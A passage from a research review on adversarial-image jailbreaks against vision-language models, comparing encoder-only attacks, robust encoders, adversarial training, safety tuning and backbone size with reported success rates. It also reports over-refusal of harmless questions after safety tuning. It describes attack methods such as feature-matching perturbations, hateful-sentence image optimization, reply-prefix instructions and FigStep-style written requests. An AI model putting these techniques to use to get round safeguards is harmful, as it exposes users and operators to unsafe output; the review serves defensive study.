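Here φ is the encoder. The optimization does not use the connector or language model. Afterwards, the full VLM described the altered picture in one sentence, and a language model judged whether that sentence matched the VLM's description of the target. The untargeted version pushed the features away from those of the original picture and succeeded if the VLM's description no longer matched that of the original. The test used 1,000 randomly paired pictures.

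| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM 7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The untargeted results show that an attacker who controls a small fraction of a model's weights can stop it from describing a picture correctly. In FastVLM, the 98.4 per cent of parameters outside the encoder almost never recovered the original content. The budgets are larger than they look, since 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. The rates are too close to 100 per cent to rank the models. Zini and colleagues give no rate for unaltered pictures, so it isn't clear how often the judge would find a mismatch between two descriptions of the same picture.

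The targeted rates vary more, but Phi-3.5-Vision's 2 per cent doesn't show that it is robust. A larger budget didn't raise the rate, which is common when an attack is badly fitted, and the untargeted attack changed the model's features easily. Zini and colleagues had to adapt the method to each encoder and may have chosen a less useful layer in Phi. Phi and Granite both tile large images, yet Phi has the lowest targeted rate and Granite the highest, so tiling alone doesn't determine the rate.

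Leaving out the language model also made the search faster. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds.

An encoder-only attack can jailbreak a model only if the target picture would have done so, because even a perfect attack just gives the altered picture the same effect as the target. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind by Shayegani and colleagues, in which the picture looks harmless but its features resemble those of a harmful one. Whether the model then complies depends on its safety tuning. An attack through the whole model can also find features that no natural picture produces, as the attack behind Qi and colleagues' panda picture probably did. The encoder is therefore enough to explain why models misdescribe pictures, but it only partly explains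 why they comply with harmful requests.

### Training an encoder to resist

If encoders are this fragile, strengthening them is an obvious defence. A robust encoder reduces J_enc, the response of the features to the pixels, in the chain-rule product used earlier to compare connectors. This weakens every attack that passes through the encoder.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes CLIP and trains it further on ImageNet pictures, without their labels. For each picture, PGD finds the perturbation that moves the features furthest, and training then pulls them back to where the original CLIP put the clean picture:

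minimize over φ:  average over x of  max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_CLIP(x)‖²

The new encoder is trained to match the output of CLIP's original encoder, so it can replace the original in a finished LLaVA without retraining the connector or the language model. The version used in most comparisons was trained with perturbations of up to 4/255.

Sim-CLIP instead passes both the clean and perturbed pictures through the encoder being trained, and maximizes the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors. To prevent the encoder from achieving this by giving every picture the same features, the method holds one vector fixed while it adjusts the other, then swaps their roles. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) uses Sim-CLIP as a jailbreak defence called Sim-CLIP+.

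Hossain and Imteaj tested LLaVA with 25 harmful requests and a universal jailbreak image at 16/255. On the version built on Llama 2 Chat, the attack success rate was 28 per cent with the CLIP encoder, 18.3 per cent with FARE and 15 per cent with Sim-CLIP+. On the Vicuna version, the rates were 34, 24 and 19.3 per cent. The encoders rank in the same order on both versions, which is encouraging, but the drop of 13 to 15 points from CLIP to Sim-CLIP+ amounts to only three or four requests. The image was made on MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, so the test shows resistance only to a transferred image.

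Their tests with toxic prompts have the same limitation. In one of them, average toxicity was slightly higher with FARE than with CLIP (21.0 against 20.8 per cent, at 16/255 on the Llama 2 version). Their explanation that Sim-CLIP+ works partly by "effectively obfuscating gradients" is more worrying, because Athalye and colleagues showed that defences of this kind tend to fail once the attacker adapts.

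### The jailbreak test in Robust-LLaVA

Fine-tuning can make CLIP more robust, but too much of it destroys what CLIP has learned. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues note that FARE therefore trains for only two passes over ImageNet. They tried two encoders, ViT-H with 632 million parameters and ViT-G with about a billion, that other researchers had trained against perturbations from the start on billions of images and captions from the web. Since these encoders' features don't match CLIP's, the team trained LLaVA's connector and Vicuna backbone on top of them, following the usual LLaVA recipe.

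For the jailbreak test, they used Qi and colleagues' white-box attack, which optimizes an image to make 66 hateful sentences likely, with a perturbation budget of 128/255. They paired the resulting image with 1,200 prompts designed to provoke toxic text and counted the replies that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.5. The table shows these counts beside the models' ordinary performance. The attacked captions come from a stronger sequence of APGD attacks. TextVQA tests whether a model can read text in images.

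| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic replies out of 1,200, at 128/255 | COCO score, no attack | COCO score, 4/255 | TextVQA accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 503 (42%) | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 422 (35%) | 106.8 | 34.6 | 24.9% |
| FARE | 299 (25%) | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4% |
| Robust ViT-H | 272 (23%) | 108.4 | 73.6 | 25.1% |
| Robust ViT-G | 137 (11%) | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3% |

Every robust encoder reduced the number of toxic replies, with ViT-G reducing it by 73 per cent. This is the best evidence that the choice of encoder affects jailbreaks as well as captions, because the attack had access to each model's gradients and every model used a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as its language model.

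The toxic-reply counts don't follow the caption scores closely, though. ViT-H and ViT-G are almost equally robust on captions, but ViT-H had twice as many toxic replies. Sim-CLIP and FARE also tie on captions but differ by 123 toxic replies, in the reverse of the order Hossain and Imteaj found. If each count rests on a single optimized image, as the description suggests, some of these differences may be due to how well one optimization run went. The study also gives no counts for a harmless image, and some of the prompts would probably draw toxic replies even with one.

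The attack budget is also 32 times the 4/255 used to train these encoders. Their training does not guarantee stable features under perturbations that large, so the optimizer may simply have had more difficulty finding a working image. Running the attack with more steps and restarts, and with no limit on how much each pixel can change, would help to test this explanation.

Robust encoders also lowered the success of HADES, an attack that puts harmful content into the picture as text and drawings. The average success rate fell from 62 per cent with CLIP to 48 with ViT-G and 45 with ViT-H. TextVQA accuracy also dropped, from 44 to about 25 per cent, which suggests that HADES succeeded less because the models often couldn't read the harmful text. Robustness to small perturbations is an unlikely reason, because the version of HADES in this test doesn't optimize pixels.

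FARE is a more useful defence when a company runs the model and an attacker can only supply images. Someone with their own copy of the model can swap the original CLIP back in, since FARE is designed to be interchangeable with it, and then attack as before.

### Adversarial training inside LLaVA

Training the encoder separately means the language model never trains on perturbed images. In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan included such images in LLaVA's second training stage. They perturbed each image by up to 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely, then trained the connector and language model to give that answer anyway, keeping the encoder frozen.

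With ordinary CLIP, this failed badly. The average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on questions fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, both were zero. The likely reason is that an attacker can make CLIP produce nearly the same features for different pictures. If

φ(x + δ) = φ(x′ + δ′)

for two pictures x and x′ that need different answers, nothing after the encoder can tell them apart. The language model then does best in training by relying less on the image, which would explain the loss on clean pictures.

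The same training also helped when the researchers started from a robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same size and structure as LLaVA's CLIP but was adversarially trained on web images and captions. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the extra training raised the average caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. Most of the robustness was present before the extra training, since LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 1.1 and zero on the same tests. When the researchers trained the encoder as well, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1, apparently because this damaged the robust features. They also report fewer toxic replies to jailbreak images with their robust encoders at every attack budget they tried.

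The study gives another indication that resolution matters little. FARE's published encoder takes 224-pixel images, and the researchers retrained it at 336. With the retrained encoder, the COCO score under the strongest attack at 8/255 was 17.9, compared with 18.0 in the 2025 study by Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, which apparently used the published version. The comparison is rough because the two studies also trained the language model differently.

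### The cost on ordinary pictures

Estimates of how much performance robust encoders lose on clean images vary widely. Hossain and Imteaj found almost no loss with Sim-CLIP+ on the Vicuna version of LLaVA, whose COCO score fell from 118.9 to 115.3. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues found that Sim-CLIP lowered the COCO score from 126.5 to 106.8 and the score for reading text from 44 to 25 per cent. *AdPO* (2025), which trains the encoder to prefer correct descriptions of clean images over descriptions produced from perturbed images, also reports that FARE loses detail. AdPO improved on FARE, but Malik, Naseer and Khan found the two similarly weak under their strongest attacks.

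A vision encoder's resistance to small pixel changes doesn't necessarily extend to ordinary image degradation. As simulated fog went from light to heavy, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14 per cent with CLIP, 84 per cent with FARE and 57 per cent with the robust ViT-G. With JPEG compression, the drop was largest with CLIP, at 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent with FARE and 2 per cent with the robust ViT-G.

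How much accuracy adversarial training takes away on clean images depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. A smaller encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone gave a clean COCO score of 77.3, compared with 121.3 for CLIP in the same study. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 120.3, and its score for reading text fell from 42.9 to 39.0 per cent. Developers could therefore get most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy by starting from an encoder like this, although the adversarially trained LLaVA built on it still lost more than half its caption score under the strongest attack at 8/255.

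## Safety tuning and size of the language backbone

Even the best of these encoders lets part of a perturbation through, so whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the language model reacts to the altered visual tokens. Developers can use safety tuning to make the language model more likely to refuse, or they can choose a larger model.

Safety tuning could protect against jailbreak images by making harmful text less probable. An attack that optimizes an image to make such text probable would then start from a higher loss, so the optimizer would need more steps or a larger perturbation budget, and might fail if the budget is tight.

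The claim about probability holds for requests that resemble the training examples, and the higher starting loss follows from it. The last step is less certain, because the loss rises only logarithmically as the probability falls. If safety tuning cuts the probability that a model begins its reply by agreeing a thousandfold, from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the loss on the agreement rises only from 2.3 to 9.2.

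The gradient doesn't fade as the target becomes less likely, either. If the target token has score z before the final softmax and probability p after it, then

∂L/∂z = p − 1

which is −0.9 at a probability of 10 per cent and −0.9999 at 0.01 per cent. An unlikely target therefore still gives a strong signal at the point where backpropagation begins. How much of the signal reaches the pixels depends on the weights of the other layers, which safety tuning also changes.

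Safety tuning makes harmful replies rare on average over its training data, but an attacker needs only one image in the allowed set B that makes them common. Such an image can exist even when the average rate is low.

### Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna under the same attack

Qi and colleagues attacked three models with differently tuned backbones. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use Vicuna, and the third model, a version of LLaVA, uses Llama 2 Chat, which the researchers considered the most thoroughly aligned open language model of the time. They paired the images optimized for each model with 1,225 text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. A classifier scored every continuation on six attributes, such as profanity and threats. The table shows the percentage of continuations that scored above 0.5 on at least one attribute.

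| Model | Backbone | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | 34.8 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna | 34.2 | 61.3 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA | Llama 2 Chat | 9.2 | 30.3 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 50.6 |

LLaVA has the lowest peak, at 52.3 per cent, but its rate rose the most, by 43.1 points compared with 32.4 for MiniGPT-4 and 27.1 for InstructBLIP. Since the starting rates differ, it is also worth calculating the rise as a share of the outputs that weren't toxic before:

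(after − before) / (100 − before)

At each model's peak, this is about 50 per cent for MiniGPT-4, 41 per cent for InstructBLIP and 47 per cent for LLaVA. By this measure, LLaVA was about as susceptible as the other two, and its lower final rate mostly reflects its lower starting rate.

The ranking is different at the smallest budget, 16/255, where the same calculation gives 29 per cent for MiniGPT-4, 41 for InstructBLIP and 23 for LLaVA. At 32/255, the figures are 38, 40 and 47. LLaVA thus went from the most resistant of the three models to the least, as one would expect if safety tuning makes attacks harder without preventing them. A second toxicity classifier also showed a large increase for LLaVA between the two budgets, from 25.6 to 39.7 per cent.

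Besides its backbone, LLaVA has a different encoder and a linear projector instead of a Q-Former. If projectors make attacks easier, as the distances measured by Carlini and colleagues suggest, Llama 2 Chat contributed more to the resistance at 16/255 than the figures show. InstructBLIP's rate falls as the budget grows, a sign of imperfect optimization, so the differences at 16/255 could partly come from how well each attack run went. The two versions of MiniGPT-4 that Carlini and colleagues tested share a connector, and attacks on the one with RLHF needed only about 8 per cent more distortion on average.

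Without an adversarial image, the classifier found no LLaVA continuations that were severely toxic or attacked people for their identity. Optimized images raised the rates to as much as 9.4 per cent for severe toxicity and 10.2 per cent for identity attacks. Safety tuning had made such text very unlikely, but the model could still write it.

### Thirty models attacked one at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked far more models under more uniform conditions. They used Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that share training code but differ in their encoders, backbones and training data. They also built 18 new VLMs by combining six language models with three encoder set-ups. They attacked 30 VLMs individually, with backbones ranging from plain Llama 2, which has no safety tuning, to Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct and Gemma Instruct.

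Each attack optimized one 512 × 512 pixel image for 50,000 steps, with eight pairs of harmful requests and compliant replies per step. The pairs came from three sources: AdvBench, whose target replies all begin with the same word of agreement; an edited set of conversations in which people had provoked a model; and a generated set covering 51 harmful topics. Claude 3 Opus then rated replies to new requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the attacker). The researchers had also tried Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, but their results often differed from the researchers' own judgement.

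Every attacked model was jailbroken in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its backbone had been safety-tuned. This is strong evidence that safety tuning doesn't stop a white-box attacker who is free to choose the image.

The result is weaker evidence that safety tuning makes no difference to the effort an attack takes. The paper states no limit on how far the pixels could move, and in the results of Qi and colleagues the advantage of Llama 2 Chat had already vanished at 32/255. The 500 steps are also an upper bound, so the attack could have succeeded on one model after 100 steps and on another after 400. The attack also had much more freedom than it needed for a single model, because an image for eight models took about as many steps as an image for one. A safety-tuned backbone could therefore be considerably harder to control without noticeably raising the number of steps.

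Another problem with the comparison is that the backbones may no longer have been very safe when the attacks began. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute every model's vulnerability partly to safety training having been accidentally removed when the VLMs were built.

### How visual training weakens refusals

Visual instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions about images. Nearly all of its training examples reward a direct answer, and little in the training objective preserves the refusals that the language model learned earlier. The model can therefore drift toward answering every request, a form of catastrophic forgetting.

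*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024) measured this by giving the same text-only prompts to a language model and to the VLM built on it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse. In the middle column, each request came with an instruction to begin the reply by agreeing. XSTest is a set of harmful questions and harmless ones that look similar. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

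| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, told to agree | XSTest, harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, all weights tuned | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, LoRA | 10.6 | 82.3 | 31.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, all weights tuned | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, LoRA | 4.4 | 82.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
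| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 |

Every VLM refused less often than its backbone. The difference was most striking for MiniGPT-v2. Its backbone, Llama 2 Chat, refused every plain AdvBench request, but MiniGPT-v2 answered 19 per cent, more than any of the LLaVA models built on Vicuna. A safer backbone therefore doesn't guarantee a safer VLM. Llama 2 Chat's safety tuning still had some effect, though. When told to agree, MiniGPT-v2 answered far fewer requests than the LLaVA models.

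Part of the loss of safety comes from harmful training data. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set of about 665,000, or roughly 0.04 per cent. When Zong and colleagues removed these and trained again, the LoRA version of the 13-billion-parameter model answered 1.0 per cent of plain AdvBench requests instead of 4.4 per cent. LoRA seems to learn from rare harmful examples more readily than full tuning does, since the two methods gave similar results once the data was cleaned. Even then, most rates stayed well above Vicuna's, so harmful examples can't be the whole cause.

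Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the text and images they used to train a VLM built on Llama 2 Chat. The success rate of harmful text requests still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent, while the model's other language abilities hardly changed. The rise was gradual, which suggests steady forgetting rather than damage from a few bad examples. It was much larger than MiniGPT-v2's, but the prompts and the judge differed. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, a 2024 study of three VLMs with different backbones, likewise found that all three were more prone to harmful replies after visual tuning, with or without jailbreak attempts.

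It is less clear where in the model the forgetting happens. Lee and colleagues compared the layers of Llama 2 Chat before and after visual tuning and found marked changes in layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to safety. This is consistent with the loss of refusals, but training changes many weights at once. Restoring only those layers would better test whether they matter most.

### Frozen and retrained backbones

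Freezing the language backbone preserves its safety alignment on text inputs. For this reason, Qi and colleagues kept Llama 2 Chat frozen, whereas LLaVA's standard recipe fine-tunes the backbone. The model's toxicity rate without an attack was only 9.2 per cent, which suggests that the alignment was preserved.

The attack still raised that rate to 52.3 per cent. Forgetting therefore can't be the main reason jailbreak images work, since they also work on a backbone that has forgotten nothing. Forgetting may make the attacker's task easier, but measuring by how much would require attacking two versions of the same VLM, one with a frozen backbone and one with a retrained one. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues made that comparison.

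Other results on frozen backbones are mixed. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, the two models with a frozen Vicuna, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, had the lowest and the highest attack success rates. Other differences between these two models therefore outweighed any effect of freezing.

According to Lee and colleagues, early VLMs with frozen language models performed poorly on visual tasks, so developers began to retrain the language model. Restoring the model's refusals after retraining is more common than keeping it frozen.

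### Safety tuning on images

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set for safety tuning, with 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests and answers. Each harmful image comes with an answer explaining why it is harmful. Each harmless image comes with two requests, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. A harmless image paired with a harmful request most closely resembles an attack with a perturbed panda, since the panda shows nothing objectionable. SPA-VL, another training set, contains preferences between answers to questions about images.

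Lee and colleagues applied both sets to VLMs built on Llama 2 Chat and on Tulu 2, which has the same architecture but was not trained with RLHF. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful reply and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

| Model | Harmful, text only | Harmful, with images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
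| Llama 2 Chat | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| after visual tuning | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| with VLGuard mixed into visual tuning | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| with VLGuard after visual tuning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu 2 after visual tuning | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| with text-only preferences added | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| with SPA-VL added | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Safety training on text carries over poorly to images, and vice versa. Preference tuning on text alone lowered the rate of harmful replies by 24 points on text requests but by less than 5 on the image benchmarks. Mixing VLGuard into visual tuning almost eliminated harmful replies on those benchmarks, but the model still gave harmful replies to 44.8 per cent of the text requests. This matters for optimized images because the attacker usually types the harmful request and uses the image only to weaken the refusal. A model could do very well on benchmarks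 with visibly harmful pictures and still readily answer harmful requests typed as text.

Applying VLGuard after visual tuning worked best on harmful requests in both media, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. Its average score on three visual benchmarks also fell from about 64 to 42 per cent, almost entirely because accuracy on one of them, MME, fell from 61.2 to 2.0 per cent. The other two scores fell by 3 and 5 points. The model had probably started refusing MME's questions or answering in the wrong format, since a real loss of visual ability would have lowered all three scores sharply.

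Lee and colleagues report that the original Llama 2 Chat refused 68 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, whereas Zong and colleagues report that it answered 68.4 per cent of them. Different system prompts could explain the gap, or one group may have swapped refusals and answers. Both groups agree, however, that visual tuning made the model refuse fewer harmless questions.

None of the requests in the table came with an optimized image. The most direct test of VLGuard against such images is a white-box attack by Zong and colleagues. The attack made the tuned models more toxic, though they remained safer than the originals. Weng and colleagues reported a zero success rate for safety-tuned LLaVA models in 2025, but their attacks mostly used transferred images. We can't tell from them how the tuned models would fare against an attacker who used the models' gradients.

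Results from 2025 on Llama 3.2 Vision are a harder test of safety tuning, because Ren and colleagues list it among the models with safety alignment after the fusion of image and text. In white-box tests by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, its baseline rate of unsafe replies was low, but the attack raised it by an amount equal to 47 per cent of the previously safe replies, compared with 30 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. The two models differ in almost every component, so this comparison doesn't show that safety tuning made Llama worse. However, a model with a low baseline rate and safety tuning on images can still be vulnerable to an attack through the whole model.

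*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a successor to VLGuard that instead tunes only the vision encoder, using safety examples along with ordinary instructions. It adds random noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15 to 70 per cent of the training images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly 3 to 38 of 255 colour steps, so many of the images are visibly grainy. The training takes about three hours on one A100 processor, far less than adversarial training of an encoder on web images would take. However, an encoder that handles random noise well may still change its output a lot when an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, because the training doesn't search for the worst one. The method also provides little evidence about the backbone, whose weights it leaves unchanged.

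### Baseline rate, effort and final rate

Safety tuning of the backbone changes how often a model produces harmful text without an attack. Before any attack, Llama 2 Chat produced about a quarter as much toxic text as Vicuna. VLGuard reduced the share of plain requests that drew a harmful reply from one model from more than half to under 1 per cent.

Safety tuning's effect on the effort an attack takes is smaller and harder to establish. The best evidence is LLaVA's resistance at 16/255 and the slightly greater distortion for the RLHF version of MiniGPT-4. Neither is conclusive, and the step counts in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues show no effect. If safety tuning does make attacks harder, it matters mainly for attackers who have to keep the image looking normal.

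Safety tuning affects the attack's final success rate least when the attacker can alter the image freely. The final rate is sometimes lower for tuned backbones, as it was for Llama 2 Chat, but mostly because their baseline was already lower. Circuit Breakers sharply lowered the final rate on Chameleon, although the attacks weren't designed to get around that defence.

An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead of using adversarial images. Ordinary visual training on filtered data can remove many of Llama 2 Chat's refusals by accident, so a short round of training meant to remove them could presumably remove more. Safety tuning, like a robust encoder, is therefore most useful when someone else runs the model and the attacker can only send it inputs.

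### Does a larger language model help?

Models with larger backbones tend to answer fewer harmful requests even without an adversarial image. In the text tests by Zong and colleagues, Vicuna 13B answered fewer than Vicuna 7B on all three measures, and the fully tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 also did better than its smaller version. The gap was smallest when the request came with an instruction to agree, at 74.2 per cent for the larger model and 78.3 per cent for the smaller one. A jailbreak image optimized to make the model begin its reply by agreeing exploits the same tendency more strongly, so the larger model may lose its advantage under such an attack.

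*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* provides the most controlled comparison under a white-box attack. It tested LLaVA with the two sizes of Vicuna and the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder. The attacks were meant to spoil captions and answers, as in the paper's encoder experiments. The table shows only the scores at a budget of 8/255 because the published figures for the other budgets seem to contain copying errors. COCO and Flickr30k are captioning tests, and the others are question sets.

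| Task | No attack, 7B | No attack, 13B | PGD, 7B | PGD, 13B | APGD, 7B | APGD, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 119.0 | 123.7 | 22.8 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Flickr30k | 77.2 | 77.6 | 13.9 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| OK-VQA | 59.2 | 62.9 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 23.1 |
| TextVQA | 36.7 | 40.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| VizWiz | 39.9 | 41.2 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| VQAv2 | 70.0 | 75.4 | 27.1 | 34.5 | 26.7 | 33.6 |

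The larger model scores higher on all six tasks, both without an attack and under an attack with a single gradient step. The single-step attack is so weak, though, that scores under it mostly reflect ordinary ability. Under APGD, the larger model scores higher on three tasks and the smaller model on the other three.

Two of the larger model's three wins are doubtful. On OK-VQA and TextVQA, APGD lowered its scores less than plain PGD did, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, and if we take the lower of the two scores for each model, the models tie on OK-VQA and the larger one leads by only one point on TextVQA. Only its 7-point lead on VQAv2 is still substantial, and that is close to the 5-point lead it had without an attack. The larger language model may just be better at guessing answers when the image is unreliable.

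Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues suggest that a larger language model doesn't help because the attack has already corrupted the encoder's features, and the language model can't recover the lost information. They add that making the encoder robust is enough. This explanation is plausible for captions and answers, which depend on interpreting the picture correctly. It applies less well to jailbreaks, because a model can refuse a typed request without understanding the picture, and a larger language model could in principle recognize the harm from the text alone.

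The available jailbreak results don't show that larger backbones are more resistant. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked backbones from 2 to 13 billion parameters and jailbroke all of them in under 500 steps. When Weng and colleagues attacked each model directly, their success rate was 62.5 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and 44 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter version. These rates include requests that the models would have answered without the attack, so the gap may not come from the attack. It could also reflect ability, because a judge counts only replies that help with the request, and a more capable model writes more of those once it complies.

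These comparisons stop at 13 billion parameters, and extending them to models of 70 billion or more would be risky. Developers may give the largest model in a family more safety tuning than the smallest, or different image training, and *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* notes that the developers of the VLMs it tested didn't disclose their exact safety measures. It is therefore unclear whether a difference between a 2-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model comes from size or training unless the developer documents both.

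## Whether models released from 2024 to 2026 resist better

Comparing old and new models can show whether design changes have together made jailbreak images less effective, but not which change helped. Rashid and Dasu (2026) write in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* that modern VLMs are robust to single-image attacks because of extensive safety training.

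The claim that newer models resist better can mean that they:

- refuse more harmful requests when nobody is attacking them,
- withstand attacks developed for earlier models, or
- withstand attacks that someone has adapted to them.

Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests and recognize tricks like those it was trained on. An attack adapted to the model searches for whatever the training missed, so a developer can make a model refuse more often and resist old attacks without making adapted attacks any harder.

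### Refusals without an attack

The models that Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested differed in safety even before any attack. When asked harmful questions without an image, LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, gave unsafe replies 18.5 per cent of the time. The three models from 2024 (Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision) did so less than 4 per cent of the time.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, found the same trend when they added a harmless photograph. The HarmBench classifier labelled 25 per cent of MiniGPT-4's replies as harmful, 14 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's and none of Qwen2-VL's. Part of this improvement may be general caution. Qwen2-VL answered only 74 per cent of 250 harmless XSTest questions, compared with 88 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and 98 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

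*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives baseline rates for more models, shown in the table as the percentage of harmful requests each model fulfilled without an attack. Its SafeBench is a different dataset from the SafeBench that Rahmatullaev and colleagues used. In MM-SafetyBench, most of the harmful content is in the image.

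| Model | Year | SafeBench | AdvBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2023 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral backbone) | 2024 | 80 | 21 | 35 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 2024 | 18 | under 1 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2025 | 14 | 0 | 33 |
| Kimi-VL | 2025 | 39 | 4 | 42 |
| GLM-4.1V Thinking | 2025 | 46 | 2 | 44 |

Newer models don't consistently fulfil fewer harmful requests. Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V fulfilled more SafeBench requests than Qwen-VL-Chat, which is two years older. Newer Qwen models fulfilled fewer requests than older ones on SafeBench but more on MM-SafetyBench. The rise may come partly from greater ability, since a model that understands the picture better can give an answer that the judge counts as useful. AdvBench is now too easy a test to distinguish between most of these models, because even Qwen-VL-Chat fulfilled only 2 per cent of its requests.

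Newer models refuse more than LLaVA on most of these tests, but the developer seems to matter at least as much as the release year.

### Attacks developed for earlier models

Testing a new model against an old attack can mean reusing an existing adversarial image or rerunning the old method on it. Reusing an image mostly tests whether the attack transfers, and poor transfer alone may explain the low attack success rates that Ren and colleagues reported for newer models on perturbed AdvBench images.

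Telling a model how to begin its reply is an old text trick that no longer makes some newer models more likely to comply. Cui, Li and colleagues tested it by adding such an instruction to their SafeBench requests, without a jailbreak image. Adding the instruction raised the success rate from 23 to 51 per cent on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 80 to 92 per cent on LLaVA-1.6. The rate fell slightly on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, to 16 and 12 per cent, and it fell from 46 to 8 per cent on GLM-4.1V. The newer models may have learned to treat such an instruction as a warning sign.

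A model can resist FigStep, the attack with written requests, and still be vulnerable to a similar attack. Cui, Li and colleagues measured FigStep success rates of 70 per cent on Qwen-VL-Chat, 45 on Qwen2-VL, 54 on Qwen2.5-VL and 88 on GLM-4.1V. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), the rate on Qwen3-VL-8B was only 3 to 4 per cent. But on the same model, a newer attack that disguises the written request succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases, and in 39 per cent when the attacker had three tries. *Seeing Through Conflicts* counts only replies with the highest harm score, so the drop from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL may look larger than it is. This doesn't affect the tenfold gap between the two attacks, because the same judge scored both.

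*PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of ready-made attacks, gives success rates of 22 to 96 per cent on Gemma 4, depending on the type of attack. Testing with only one type could therefore make the model look fairly safe or almost unprotected.

None of these attacks needs the model's gradients. The closest test of an old gradient attack on a newer model is by Cui, Li and colleagues, who ran Qi and colleagues' method on Qwen2-VL for 5,000 steps. This method optimises an image to make the model more likely to produce hateful sentences. The resulting image lowered the attack success rate from 18 to 1 per cent on SafeBench and from 26 to 5 per cent on MM-SafetyBench.

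The optimization itself probably worked. When Wang, Wang and Zhang used the same hateful sentences against Qwen2-VL with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the average toxicity score of its text continuations rose from 39 to 51 per cent, so the image could still change the tone of the text. But the spillover to compliance with harmful requests that Qi and colleagues saw on MiniGPT-4 seems to have disappeared. This would be a real improvement, though it protects only against an attacker who relies on that spillover, and an attacker can optimize for compliance directly.

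### One target phrase or many

Rahmatullaev and colleagues did this with a separate image for each of their four models. In the first version, the target was the same phrase of agreement for every question. They also added faint random noise during the optimization, because rounding the pixels to save the image as an ordinary file could otherwise break the attack.

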